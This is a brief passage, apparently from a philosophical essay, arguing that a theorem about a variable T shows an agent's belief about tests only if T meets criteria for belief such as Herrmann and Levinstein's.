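Even then, the theorem would be about a variable, *T*. Whether *T* represents a belief about the tests depends on whether it meets criteria like those of Herrmann and Levinstein. They chose these criteria partly for their usefulness to researchers. Someone with a different theory of belief could accept the proof and still deny that *a* believed what it reported.
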